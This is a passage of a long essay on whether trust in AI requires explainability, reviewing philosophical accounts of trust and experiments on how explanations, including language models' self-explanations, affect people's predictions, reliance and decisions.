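The first two apply everywhere. The third is enough for routine work, such as watching the same two black holes at the same resolution as before. The fourth, which Doboszewski and Elder call robustness, is for cases with no established results to test against. Robustness here means agreement between independent methods, and the telescope team already relies on it. Astronomers believe in the bright ring because several imaging methods agree on it, but they treat the brightest spots on the ring as artefacts because the methods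 disagree about where they are.

A model trained on too narrow a range of data can fail on new data, as an example from cosmology shows. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues trained a model on simulated galaxies, and from a single galaxy it could estimate the density of matter in the whole simulated universe to within about 10 percent. It failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations. Because the network is opaque, the researchers couldn't easily find out what it had learned from the first set.

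The conditions also count against PRIMO, a method that produced an image of the M87 black hole about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes which fine details tend to accompany coarse ones, and used those patterns to add detail that the telescopes couldn't resolve. It doesn't use a deep network, and Doboszewski and Elder consider its algorithm less opaque than methods that do. They still think nobody should rely on the extra detail, because no independent method can confirm it. PRIMO also can't easily serve as a check on the 2019 image, because its simulations assumed a mass for the black hole that came partly from that image's data. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's real resolution, which is better supported.

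In this field, a fairly transparent method can fail the conditions while an opaque one passes them, which is good evidence that transparency and reliability are separate questions. Doboszewski and Elder also suggest that if confidence in opaque methods can be justified in such a difficult field, it can probably be justified in many easier ones. This is only partly convincing. Black-hole imaging is difficult because nobody can visit the object, whereas a hospital can take a biopsy, but astronomers have it easier in other ways. They return to the same two objects for years, they can run several independent methods on the same data, and, as Doboszewski and Elder note, a biased image of a black hole is unlikely to do anyone serious harm. A hospital sees new patients every day, may have only one system, and has to decide before the biopsy result arrives.

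## Does trust require more than reliability?

A hospital with enough evidence that an opaque system is reliable may be justified in believing its answers. Many philosophers would still say that the hospital relies on the system but doesn't trust it. Durán and Pozzi summarize the usual view of trust between people as reliance plus an "extra factor". Depending on what that factor is, it may be impossible to trust software, or possible only once somebody can explain it.

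### What trust adds to reliance

Suppose two dermatologists are equally accurate, but one is careful because she wants her patients to be well and the other because she is afraid of a lawsuit. A patient can rely on either. But for the philosopher Annette Baier, whom Hatherley quotes in *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2020), trust means relying on someone's goodwill rather than on their "dependable habits" or their fear. On that account, the patient can trust only the first dermatologist.

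By Karen Jones's definition in *Data over dialogue* (2025), you trust someone if you are optimistic about their goodwill and expect them to be moved by the thought that you are counting on them, so general kindness is not enough. For Russell Hardin, you trust someone if you believe that your interests are part of theirs. A dermatologist who looks after her patients because she wants to keep them might therefore meet his definition even if she feels little warmth towards them.

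Katherine Hawley argues that trust involves commitment as well as reliability. A dermatologist has taken on the job of examining skin, so her patients can trust or distrust her to do it. They neither trust nor distrust her to repair their cars, because she never agreed to. Hawley sees distrust as more than a lack of trust because it includes a moral criticism.

A person's motives affect how we feel about her, but they are also evidence of how she will behave in conditions where nobody has tested her. A dermatologist who is careful only because she fears lawsuits may get careless with a patient who would never find out about a mistake, while one who cares about her patients probably won't. Goodwill can therefore make a person more robust. A lesion classifier has no motives, so evidence of how it will behave in untested conditions has to come from elsewhere, such as tests at more hospitals.

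Durán and Pozzi illustrate the gap between reliance and trust with Wu and Zhang's face-recognition network. They grant that the network is reliable, because it reportedly identified criminals with 95 percent accuracy, but argue that a judge still couldn't trust it. Sending someone to prison over the curve of a nose would violate due process. The network also can't take responsibility for its output or have good intentions towards the defendant. (Durán's later verdict that the network is unreliable seems more accurate.)

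They are right about the judge, but the network's lack of good intentions doesn't seem to be the reason. Suppose a kind and conscientious expert could pick out criminals by their noses with the same accuracy. A judge who sentenced people on her word would violate due process just as badly, because courts should punish people for what they did and not for resembling others who did it. The example shows that a reliable output can be the wrong basis for a decision, but not that goodwill would make it the right one.

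### Can anyone trust software?

Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on AI but can't trust it. According to Durán and Pozzi, he considers three kinds of theory of trust. Affective theories, like Baier's and Jones's, require goodwill. Normative theories require the trusted party to have obligations and be open to blame. Hatherley explains that on the normative view, we rely on people when we predict what they will do, and trust them when we judge that they ought to do it. Software has no goodwill and can't deserve blame, so both kinds of theory exclude it unless we treat it as a person. Rational-choice theories require only a calculation that the trusted party will probably do what it is trusted to do. Software can meet that requirement, but Ryan thinks it leaves no difference between trust and reliance, so he would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI".

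Other critics think talk of trusting AI does harm. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and an instrument of ethics washing, according to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025). Bryson fears that companies will escape liability by blaming the supposed autonomy of their software. DeCamp and Tilburt worry that patients who come to equate trust with accuracy may trust a doctor less because a machine is more accurate, even though her concern for them doesn't depend on accuracy.

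Philosophers who defend trust in AI usually weaken what trust requires beyond reliability, or locate it elsewhere. Starke and colleagues attribute minimal agency to AI. They borrow Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which its owner can't take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps enforce a rule, so they count it as an agent in a weak sense, and they think an AI system can be one too. But nobody holds a key responsible for anything, and responsibility was the main reason for asking whether AI has agency.

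*Beyond the algorithm* describes Simion and Kelp's view that trustworthiness is a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On this view, an AI system gets its obligations from its functions, which come from either its designers' intentions or a history of successful performance. A lesion classifier with a strong disposition to fulfil both kinds of function would be fully trustworthy, even without goodwill. *Trustworthy AI: responses to commentators* reports Song's objection that anything we can trust can also betray us, so the account oddly implies that software can betray people.

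Ferrario and colleagues say that people trust a system when they rely on it without continuing to check whether they should. This definition involves neither morality nor feelings. Suppose a doctor who is new to the sealed version compares its answers with biopsies, then stops after a year of good results. She now has what they call simple trust. Simple trust describes only the doctor, so she could have it in the always-benign version too. If she also believes that the system is trustworthy, she has what they call paradigmatic trust.

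Durán and Pozzi doubt that simple trust differs from reliance, since people often rely on things without monitoring them, as when they expect a lamp to light without checking it first. Simple trust also creates a practical problem, because a doctor who has it is the least likely to notice when an update has made her year of comparisons out of date.

C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) offers a similar account, which the philosopher Sam Baron explained in an interview for Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). To trust something in this sense is to rely on it and stop asking whether you should. Someone who tests every rung while climbing a ladder relies on it but doesn't trust it. The trusted thing doesn't need a mind, so people can trust tools in this way. They do so partly by choice, because constantly questioning a tool would get in the way of using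 it.

In Nickel's discretionary account, trust includes a moral element. A doctor trusts an AI system when she gives it authority over a decision that used to be hers, much as people give a lawyer power of attorney. She predicts that the system will work and also believes that it ought to. Its designers and developers are obliged to make sure that it does, and in trusting the system she also trusts them.

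Sutrop goes further, arguing that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* likewise treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. Durán and Pozzi reply that developers can't always foresee what a learning system will do. That is true, but developers can still be responsible for how thoroughly they test the system and whether they disclose the results. A patient could reasonably feel betrayed by a company that knew about the one-camera version's problem and didn't disclose it.

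### The argument over explainability

In September 2024 the Australian government published a policy on its own use of AI, in which it noted that public trust was low and asked for that use to be transparent and explainable. Policies like this are based on the assumption that trust requires explanation. Baron (2025) argues in *Trust, Explainability and AI* that this assumption is wrong for every kind of trust that suits AI.

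His argument starts with reliance. He imagines somebody finding an alien device that recommends recipes. She uses it for a long time, and the recipes keep matching her tastes. It seems fine for her to rely on the device, although nobody could explain it even in principle. People can assess a diagnostic system similarly, by comparing its answers with the diseases that patients turn out to have, in several countries and under different conditions. An explanation would make relying on such a system easier, but it isn't strictly necessary.

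Baron classes Nguyen's unquestioning attitude and Nickel's discretionary authority as moderate kinds of trust. These kinds add something about the user to reliance, such as a willingness to stop asking questions. Baron thinks that if a good record makes it reasonable to rely on a system, it can also make it reasonable to stop questioning that system. People already use most technology without questioning it.

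Strong kinds of trust also involve expectations about motives. If you trust a friend to look after your cat, you may expect her to do it out of goodwill or a sense of obligation. To have good grounds for that expectation, you need to understand why she acts as she does, so Baron accepts that explainability is necessary here. But he thinks nobody should have this kind of trust in today's AI, because it lacks the mental states that goodwill and moral commitment require. He concludes that explainability is necessary only for kinds of trust that are inappropriate for AI.

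Fan responded to Baron in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025). According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Baron claims that people can appropriately trust unexplainable AI if they have good enough evidence from past cases, while Fan claims that the opacity of such systems makes it inappropriate to trust them. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan claims.

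Other authors' arguments could support Fan. Duede (2022) denies that past reliability alone, which he calls "brute inductive considerations", can justify relying on deep-learning models. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* describes trust as naïve if it rests only on the principle that the future will be like the past. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) is closer to Fan's conclusion. It holds that a clinician needs sufficient reason to believe that an AI system is a trustworthy source of knowledge, and that opacity directly undermines that reason.

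Baron's argument is often harder to make than it is for the alien device. The device's owner finds out the same evening whether a recipe was good, a failure spoils one dinner, and her tastes change slowly. If the device recommended cancer treatments instead, she might wait years for each result, and she wouldn't know which differences between patients mattered. Its record would then be a much poorer guide to the next patient.

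Baron can accept this, because he requires the inductive basis to be sound. Fan's claim seems too strong, since some opaque systems have good records in conditions that rarely change. But Baron's conclusion is less useful to a hospital than it first appears, because working out whether a record covers the next patient can require some idea of what the system responds to, as we saw with the reference-class problem. An explanation can be part of the evidence that the inductive basis is sound, even if trust doesn't generally require one.

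Whether explainability is necessary depends on the notion of trust:

| Notion of trust | What it adds to reliance | Is an explanation of the software necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance alone | Nothing | No, though it helps |
| Reliance without monitoring (Ferrario and colleagues) | The user stops checking | No, if the record is good enough |
| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | The user stops asking whether to rely on it | No, if the record is good enough |
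| Discretionary authority (Nickel) | The user hands over a decision and expects the system to work as it should | No, if the record is good enough |
| Goodwill, responsiveness, shared interests or commitment (Baier, Jones, Hardin, Hawley) | The trusted party has suitable motives or has taken on an obligation | Yes, but this trust doesn't suit current AI |
| Trust in the makers (Sutrop) | The makers have suitable motives or obligations | No, but people need to understand the makers' conduct |

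Baron doesn't discuss every row in these terms, but his reasoning about the unquestioning attitude applies equally to reliance without monitoring. When people trust the makers, they need to understand why the company behaved as it did, which they could learn from its test reports and its response to complaints.

Much of this disagreement is about what the word "trust" means. Ryan and Nguyen could agree that the sealed version is accurate and has no goodwill, and still disagree about whether a doctor who uses it without questioning it trusts it. Giubilini says whether we can trust AI depends on how we define trust.

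"Explainability" also changes meaning. Explaining why a friend is looking after your cat means giving her motives, whereas explaining a neural network's output usually means describing its computation. A perfectly faithful saliency map of the sealed version would show which pixels influenced its answer, but would provide no evidence of goodwill. So the "yes" in the table is a poor argument for adding saliency maps to medical software. Beyond these differences in meaning, the dispute is about evidence, specifically how far a system's record can justify relying on it without checking it when conditions may change.

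Separating the kinds of trust can also settle arguments that are obscured by using one word for all of them. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on research by Malle and Ullman, who studied how ordinary people use words related to trust and found four facets. Performance trust covers being reliable and capable, while moral trust covers being sincere and ethical. Wood imagines one weapon system that reliably finds and hits enemy vehicles but takes no account of nearby civilians, and another that hits fewer vehicles because it holds fire when civilians might die. Wood thinks rating the two on a single scale of trustworthiness would be a mistake.

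His example depends partly on how people define the task. If the task is to hit vehicles, the second system is less reliable. If it is to hit vehicles only where the law allows, the first system fails every time it strikes unlawfully, and restraint counts as good performance. A better specification can therefore turn part of moral trust into something engineers can test. It can't make the system sincere, and somebody still has to decide which strikes are acceptable.

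### Trust in the surrounding institutions

Even if software can't have goodwill or take on commitments, the people who build and use it can. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) argues that transparency matters for trust because, when something morally important is at stake, people care how and why an outcome comes about as well as whether the system works. He thinks explanation methods can help but have limits. He proposes making the whole socio-technical context worthy of trust, meaning the system together with the people and organisations that build, check and use it.

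Most patients will never see the lesion classifier, only a doctor who has seen its output. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* therefore considers trust at three levels. Patients have to trust their doctors to interpret the output responsibly, doctors have to trust the tool, and institutions have to trust that they can introduce it without lowering their ethical and professional standards.

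Institutions also help to explain why people trust medicines that nobody fully understands. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue that people trust paracetamol, for example, because of clinical trials, regulators and their own doctors. They add that people wouldn't trust a drug approved by the US regulator, the FDA, if they generally believed that the FDA had no interest in protecting patients. That belief is about the regulator's motives, so trust here again involves something like Baier's goodwill. The paper also warns that institutions can abuse trust and may have less credibility than they claim.

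However, good institutions can't make up for a bad system. A well-meaning company could sell the one-camera version to a well-meaning clinic before either knew about the problem with other cameras. Patients would be dealing with honest people, but the software would still get 30 percent of the clinic's photographs wrong. Institutions are valuable largely for what they do about reliability, such as demanding tests with other cameras, recording failures and withdrawing software that doesn't work.

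### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

Babic and his co-authors propose that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable, even if nobody can explain it. They suggest that a model is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes expected benefits and harms. That case can rest on normative reasons alone, so nobody has to discover the model's motivating reasons.

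They describe a model that estimates when a patient will die. Explaining the estimate wouldn't settle whether doctors should tell the patient, who might find the news devastating. In another of their cases, a model decides who gets a donated organ. The main question is whether the distribution is fair, and explaining the computation doesn't answer it.

They also argue that understanding isn't enough for trust. In their example, a simple, transparent algorithm allocates organs by socially accepted criteria, but cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if she drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would trust it less. Like the ruler version of the lesion software, it is fully explainable but doesn't deserve trust.

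One proposed model of justification is the American appeal court. An appeal judge checks for legal errors and assesses whether the stated reasons are sound. She usually accepts the trial court's findings of fact and doesn't investigate the trial judge's true motives. The comparison shows that people can review a decision without knowing its real cause. But a trial judge states her own reasons and has to defend the decision on those grounds, whereas an opaque model may produce none. Someone else then has to write the justification, and nothing guarantees that the model's next decision will be consistent with it.

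The red sports car example is also a problem for their own proposal. Suppose the organ model is opaque, and patients normally have a 40 percent chance of an organ, but the rule lowers this to 36 percent for drivers of red sports cars. Among 50 such drivers, on average 18 get an organ instead of 20. There are always more suitable patients than organs, so the hospital could give a respectable reason for each of the 32 refusals and never discover the rule. A difference of two patients would be hard to detect even by comparing groups, and nobody would make that comparison without already suspecting that the car mattered.

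Babic and his co-authors could reply that justification applies to the overall pattern of allocation and not just to single decisions. That is a better test, but insight into the model would help people decide which patterns to look for. Justification and explanation therefore seem to complement each other. Even when people have shown that a known policy is acceptable, a faithful explanation can reveal that the model is following a different one.

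The people affected may also want different things from an explanation. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) distinguishes the warranted trust of people who receive decisions from the autonomy of people who make them. In Baron's example, the government tells a woman that she owes a large welfare debt. If officials can say only that an AI system calculated the debt, she has nothing to challenge. A list of the payments and rules behind the debt would let her check it, even if the list didn't describe the system's computation. An official deciding whether to follow the system needs to know more about how it arrives at such figures.

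### Other people's minds

Nobody knows in detail what happens in a doctor's brain when she makes a diagnosis, yet people trust doctors. Pande used this kind of comparison in an article arguing that AI's black box is nothing to fear. Berjon objects that the argument has two hidden premises, both of which he rejects: that AI is opaque in the same way as human intelligence, and that opacity is all that matters for trust.

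The best answer to the comparison builds on both objections. People understand one another's reasons much better than one another's neurons. A patient can ask his dermatologist why she wants to remove a mole, and she can say that it has grown. A colleague can ask why she left a similar mole on another patient. Her answers may be inaccurate, but they commit her to claims that colleagues can check. She also has training, a licence she could lose and usually some concern for her patients. People's trust in her rests on all of this, and being as hard to understand as a brain doesn't give a network any of these grounds for trust.

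Koskinen makes a related demand in science. As Peters describes her argument, somebody must be able to say on request what a classification is based on and explain the criteria for individual cases. Peters replies by comparing AI with human scientists, and adds that conclusions from evidence always carry some risk of error, even when no AI is involved. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete transparency from machines but not from people, though experts who can give only partial reasons still differ from a system that can give none.

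There may also be limits to what any expert can explain. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge. In this model, explanation can fail even when both sides communicate perfectly and want the same thing, and explainers who know more may have greater difficulty. If that applies to real experts, patients will always have to accept some conclusions from people or machines without fully understanding them, but that doesn't mean they should accept them from a system with a poor record.

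The comparison therefore counts against the claim that opacity alone makes trust inappropriate, but it gives no reason to trust a particular system. Wood suggests that dogs are a better starting point than people. He wants soldiers and doctors to think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems. A dog handler can't read the animal's mind, but she can train with it and learn its strengths and limits, and she remains responsible for how she uses it. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect. It suits a system that stays the same for years better than one that its makers keep retraining, because users might have to relearn the system's strengths and limits after each update.

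## Do explanations help people trust AI when they should?

People can learn what an AI system can do by working with it, and many hope that explanations will help them learn this faster. If a doctor can see why the software classified a lesion as malignant, she should have a better idea of when to trust it. Researchers can test whether explanations have this effect, because it depends on how people behave.

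### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, collected other researchers' statements that explanations make people trust AI. They called this idea the explainability-trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the system, such as a doctor or a patient.

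The reviewed evidence was too mixed to support the general hypothesis that explanations increase trust. Some experiments found that they did, but others found no effect. Kizilcec and colleagues found that too much information eroded trust, and Papenmeier and colleagues found that explanations either made no difference or reduced it.

Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons why an explanation might fail to increase trust. The user may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a fault, or the user may not understand it. In the second case, the user ought to trust the system less. If a doctor learns that the ruler version looks for rulers and loses trust in it, an experiment should not count that as a failure of the explanation.

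They therefore advise designers to aim for trustworthiness instead of trust. By their definition, a system is trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A cancer detector can thus be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about it.

They give practical, moral and long-term reasons for this advice. Designers have more control over how a system works than over users' attitudes, which also depend on advertising, friends and past experience. A racist system in a courtroom does more harm than a fair one, whether or not the judge trusts it. And people who learn to trust a bad system will probably stop when it fails them, while trust in a good one can grow over time.

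Explanations still have a role because they can give someone the justification that the definition requires. Kästner and colleagues call this a theoretical point rather than an empirical one. What counts as a justification is indeed a theoretical question, but whether a particular saliency map gives a busy doctor enough understanding to justify her belief is at least partly an empirical one. A good test record might also justify her belief without any explanation.

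### Calibrated trust in numbers

Explanations could increase trust but leave it less well calibrated. In an invented example, an AI system gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a user accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. When the system adds explanations, she accepts 78 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
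|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted, out of 100 | 90 | 96 |
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 (95%) | 78 (97.5%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 14 (70%) | 18 (90%) |

The user now accepts 96 percent of answers, up from 90 percent, which would please a company that wanted people to use its product. But she has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between her acceptance rates for the two has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 7.5.

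Her decisions get worse too. Suppose the only two possible answers are "benign" and "malignant", so that rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one. Without explanations she makes 76 + 6 = 82 correct decisions, slightly more than the system would make alone. With explanations she makes 78 + 2 = 80, no more than the system would make alone.

Calibrated trust has to vary from case to case, or at least between kinds of case. Matching the overall level of trust to the system's accuracy isn't enough. If a system got 80 of 100 answers right and a user accepted 80 of the 100 at random, her acceptance rate would equal the system's accuracy, but she would accept about 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. She would also reject about 4 wrong answers, so only about 68 of her 100 decisions would be correct.

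Trusting an automated system too much can be fatal. Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) cites the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, whose pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. People can also trust a system too little, as participants did in the experiment on fake hotel reviews that Buijsman cites.

### Can people predict what a model will do?

If an explanation has taught someone how a model works, they should be able to predict its answers to new cases. Researchers call this simulatability. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested it in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 trained undergraduates and two neural networks. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other estimated whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

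In one test, students studied 16 examples with the network's answers, then predicted its answers to new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw a case and the network's answer, then predicted its answer to an edited version, with and without an explanation of the original. Hase and Bansal balanced cases the network got right against cases it got wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the correct answer.

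Before seeing explanations, the students predicted about 63 percent of the answers on reviews and 71 percent on incomes. The researchers then tested five explanation methods. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points. A method that compares each case with a similar known example raised accuracy on edited cases by almost 10 points.

No other improvement was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and at the usual threshold chance would produce one significant result on average, so even these two successes are not very secure. But most estimates had margins of error of 8 to 13 points, so the other methods might have had moderate benefits that the study was too small to detect.

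The students' ratings didn't predict how useful the explanations were for edited cases. The students rated a combination of several methods among the best, but it brought no clear improvement.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger set of experiments, in which about 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model simple enough to read directly. Some participants could see how the model calculated a price, while others saw only the result. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

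Participants who could see how the two-fact model worked were better at predicting its prices, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see how a model worked were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect this was because of information overload.

### Explanations that language models give of themselves

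Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which might be more useful than weights or coloured pixels. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested this with 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one.

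After people saw explanations, their average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which may not be a real improvement. No group looked at the question a second time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from the second look.

The participants' comments show that they did best when an explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. At other times, a plausible detail misled them. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where the explanation was persuasive but didn't show what determined the model's next answer.

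Most recent studies replace the human participants with other language models, which are cheaper and can make thousands of predictions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), the largest such study discussed here, tested explanations from 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a second patient who differed in at most two recorded features, such as age.

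The researchers measured the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, they add 9 of the 30 points that could be gained, or 30 percent. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11 to 37 percent, and the raw improvement ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points. This is good evidence that the explanations contained useful information about the models' behaviour.

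Much of that information was about the task, though, and any competent explanation would have included it. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the replacements achieved roughly 90 percent of the original gain. The researchers take the remaining difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack, which may be right.

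The explanations also led all five predictors to the wrong answer in about 6 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and its stated principle was not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had believed the stated principle would have predicted the wrong choice.

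The form of the explanation also matters. In a later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three small language models questions about short passages of text, and used another model to predict their answers to further questions. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, compared with only 3 to 4 points for explanations written afterwards. Naming the sentence that had most influenced the answer added 10 to 17 points, but naming the most influential word added almost nothing. When a language model rewrote this evidence into smoother prose, the gain was only about 2 points.

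Even here, much of the help came from what the explanations revealed about the passage rather than the model. One model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points, but also improved predictions of other models' answers by an average of 18 points. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that explanations helped with predictions about news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

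The least encouraging result comes from methods that examine a model's internal activity. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary use and then edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed what a line of code did in 26 of 30 attempts. The code named two numbers "max" and "min", although its result could be larger than "max". After the researchers renamed the numbers "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 attempts.

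They then asked another language model to predict which edits would change such behaviour. Three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, gave it no advantage over reading the conversation alone. The tools' output usually covered both the relevant feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but almost never included a statement that one caused the other. One tool's output included such a statement in only 0.6 percent of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour.

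People may benefit less from explanations than the language models now used in their place. In the study with 28 participants, explanations improved accuracy by about 30 points on average for a weaker language model and 15 for a stronger one, but by only 2 for the people. Part of the difference may be that the language models could decline to guess. But on the questions that people also answered, the model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. The language model results show that explanations contain information, but they don't show that a doctor would be able to extract it.

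### Do explanations improve decisions?

Predicting a model's behavior is useful mainly if it leads to better decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this with an AI system about as accurate as the people it advised. Participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law-school entrance exam.

The advice often made people more accurate than either they or the system would have been alone. Explanations did not increase this benefit. They made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong, as in the invented example above.

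*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) compared explaining a model's answers with the simpler approach of showing its confidence in each one. Participants predicted people's incomes with the model's advice. When they could see its confidence, they relied on it more in the cases where it was more confident, so their trust was better calibrated. Explanations of individual answers did not have this effect.

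But the better calibration didn't make the final decisions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the model tended to be hard for the participants too, so a participant who correctly doubted the model often had no better answer. A doctor may likewise be right to distrust the software's answer for an unusual lesion and still not know what the lesion is.

Results with language models look similar. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a model's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation was inconsistent, a flaw that served as a useful warning.

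The broadest evidence on joint performance is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a fairly small 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI system gave explanations made no significant difference to this result.

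That comparison is demanding, since nobody can always know beforehand whether the person or the system will do better. The experiments also used many different kinds of explanation, so an average effect near zero could hide some that help. Still, the result counts against the idea that adding any explanation will make people and AI work better together.

### What people say about their trust

Many studies simply ask participants whether they trust a system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies, mostly of AI that doesn't generate text or images. They found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which means that one accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in the other. They call this "moderate" in their summary, but it is weak by the scale they use in the paper.

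The results also varied more between studies than chance would explain. Given the variation that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4, so the average is a poor guide to what would happen in a particular clinic.

A correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, because people who already like a system may rate it as both more understandable and more trustworthy. 60 of the 90 studies also measured trust mainly through questionnaires, which can't show whether people trusted the system more when it was right.

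Sometimes trust has little to do with how a system works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna that helped residents estimate their carbon footprints. Participants appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but it didn't much affect their view of the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had made it, rather than a company trying to make money.

In another article, Atf and Lewis suggest that people might also distrust an explanation if it seems designed to persuade them. They contrast "trust enforcement", which selects information to make people trust a system, with "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. If the makers of the one-camera version showed doctors only its best explanations, they might get higher trust scores, but the doctors would be no better prepared for a new camera.

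### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when we separate what people say from what they do. Explanations can slightly raise the trust people report and greatly raise their confidence without changing the quality of their decisions. This is worrying because users of an unreliable system should avoid confidence that isn't matched by accuracy.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on how hard the task is. If a doctor can see immediately that a lesion is harmless, she doesn't need an explanation. If she has no idea what it is, she may be unable to judge whether the explanation makes sense. Explanations are most likely to help when she can't easily find the answer herself but can recognise a bad reason for the AI's answer.

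The effect of an explanation also depends on whether checking it takes less effort than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 731 people who solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI system. Explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice when the maze was hard, but not when it was easy. Explanations that were easier to check reduced it more. People also accepted wrong advice less often when they could earn more for being right.

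An explanation can help people judge an AI's answer by making it easier to check. Solving a long equation may take ten minutes, but anyone can check the solution by putting it back into the equation. If a language model says that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy and cites a page of the official guidance, a doctor can check the claim in a few seconds by reading that page. A saliency map may show her that a network used a lesion's border, but she still has to examine the lesion much as she would have without the map to find out whether the border indicates cancer.

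Even an explanation that people can check helps only if it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, or if its being true is enough to settle the question. The page of guidance supports the answer about the drug, regardless of why the model gave it. But an unfaithful map could convince a doctor that the network used the border when it had used a ruler.

### Is running the model enough?

Shen thinks researchers have overemphasized explanations. He claims that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust in AI, but that being able to run a black-box model at will is both. He means trust in software as a tool and sets aside whether the people who deploy it have good intentions.

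On his account, people always trust a model to do something in particular, which he calls a contract. For the lesion software, the contract might be to catch at least 95 percent of cancers at clinics with any common camera. A "behaviour certificate" is a piece of evidence together with a conclusion about how the model behaves, such as a test at 20 hospitals. How far the model deserves trust is then the probability

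P(the model fulfils the contract | the behaviour certificates).

Someone who can run the model on any data can in principle produce whatever evidence she needs about its behaviour. Shen concludes that running the model is sufficient and that interpretability would add insight but isn't necessary. He argues that interpretability isn't sufficient either, since software engineers test complicated programs even when they can read every line. He limits this last claim to "many real problems", because people can sometimes judge a simple model by inspection alone.

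The experiments mostly support what he says about interpretability. In the apartment study, people who could see the whole calculation still missed the model's large mistakes, so seeing how a model works wasn't enough to catch them. Explanations also improved decisions too rarely to count as generally necessary.

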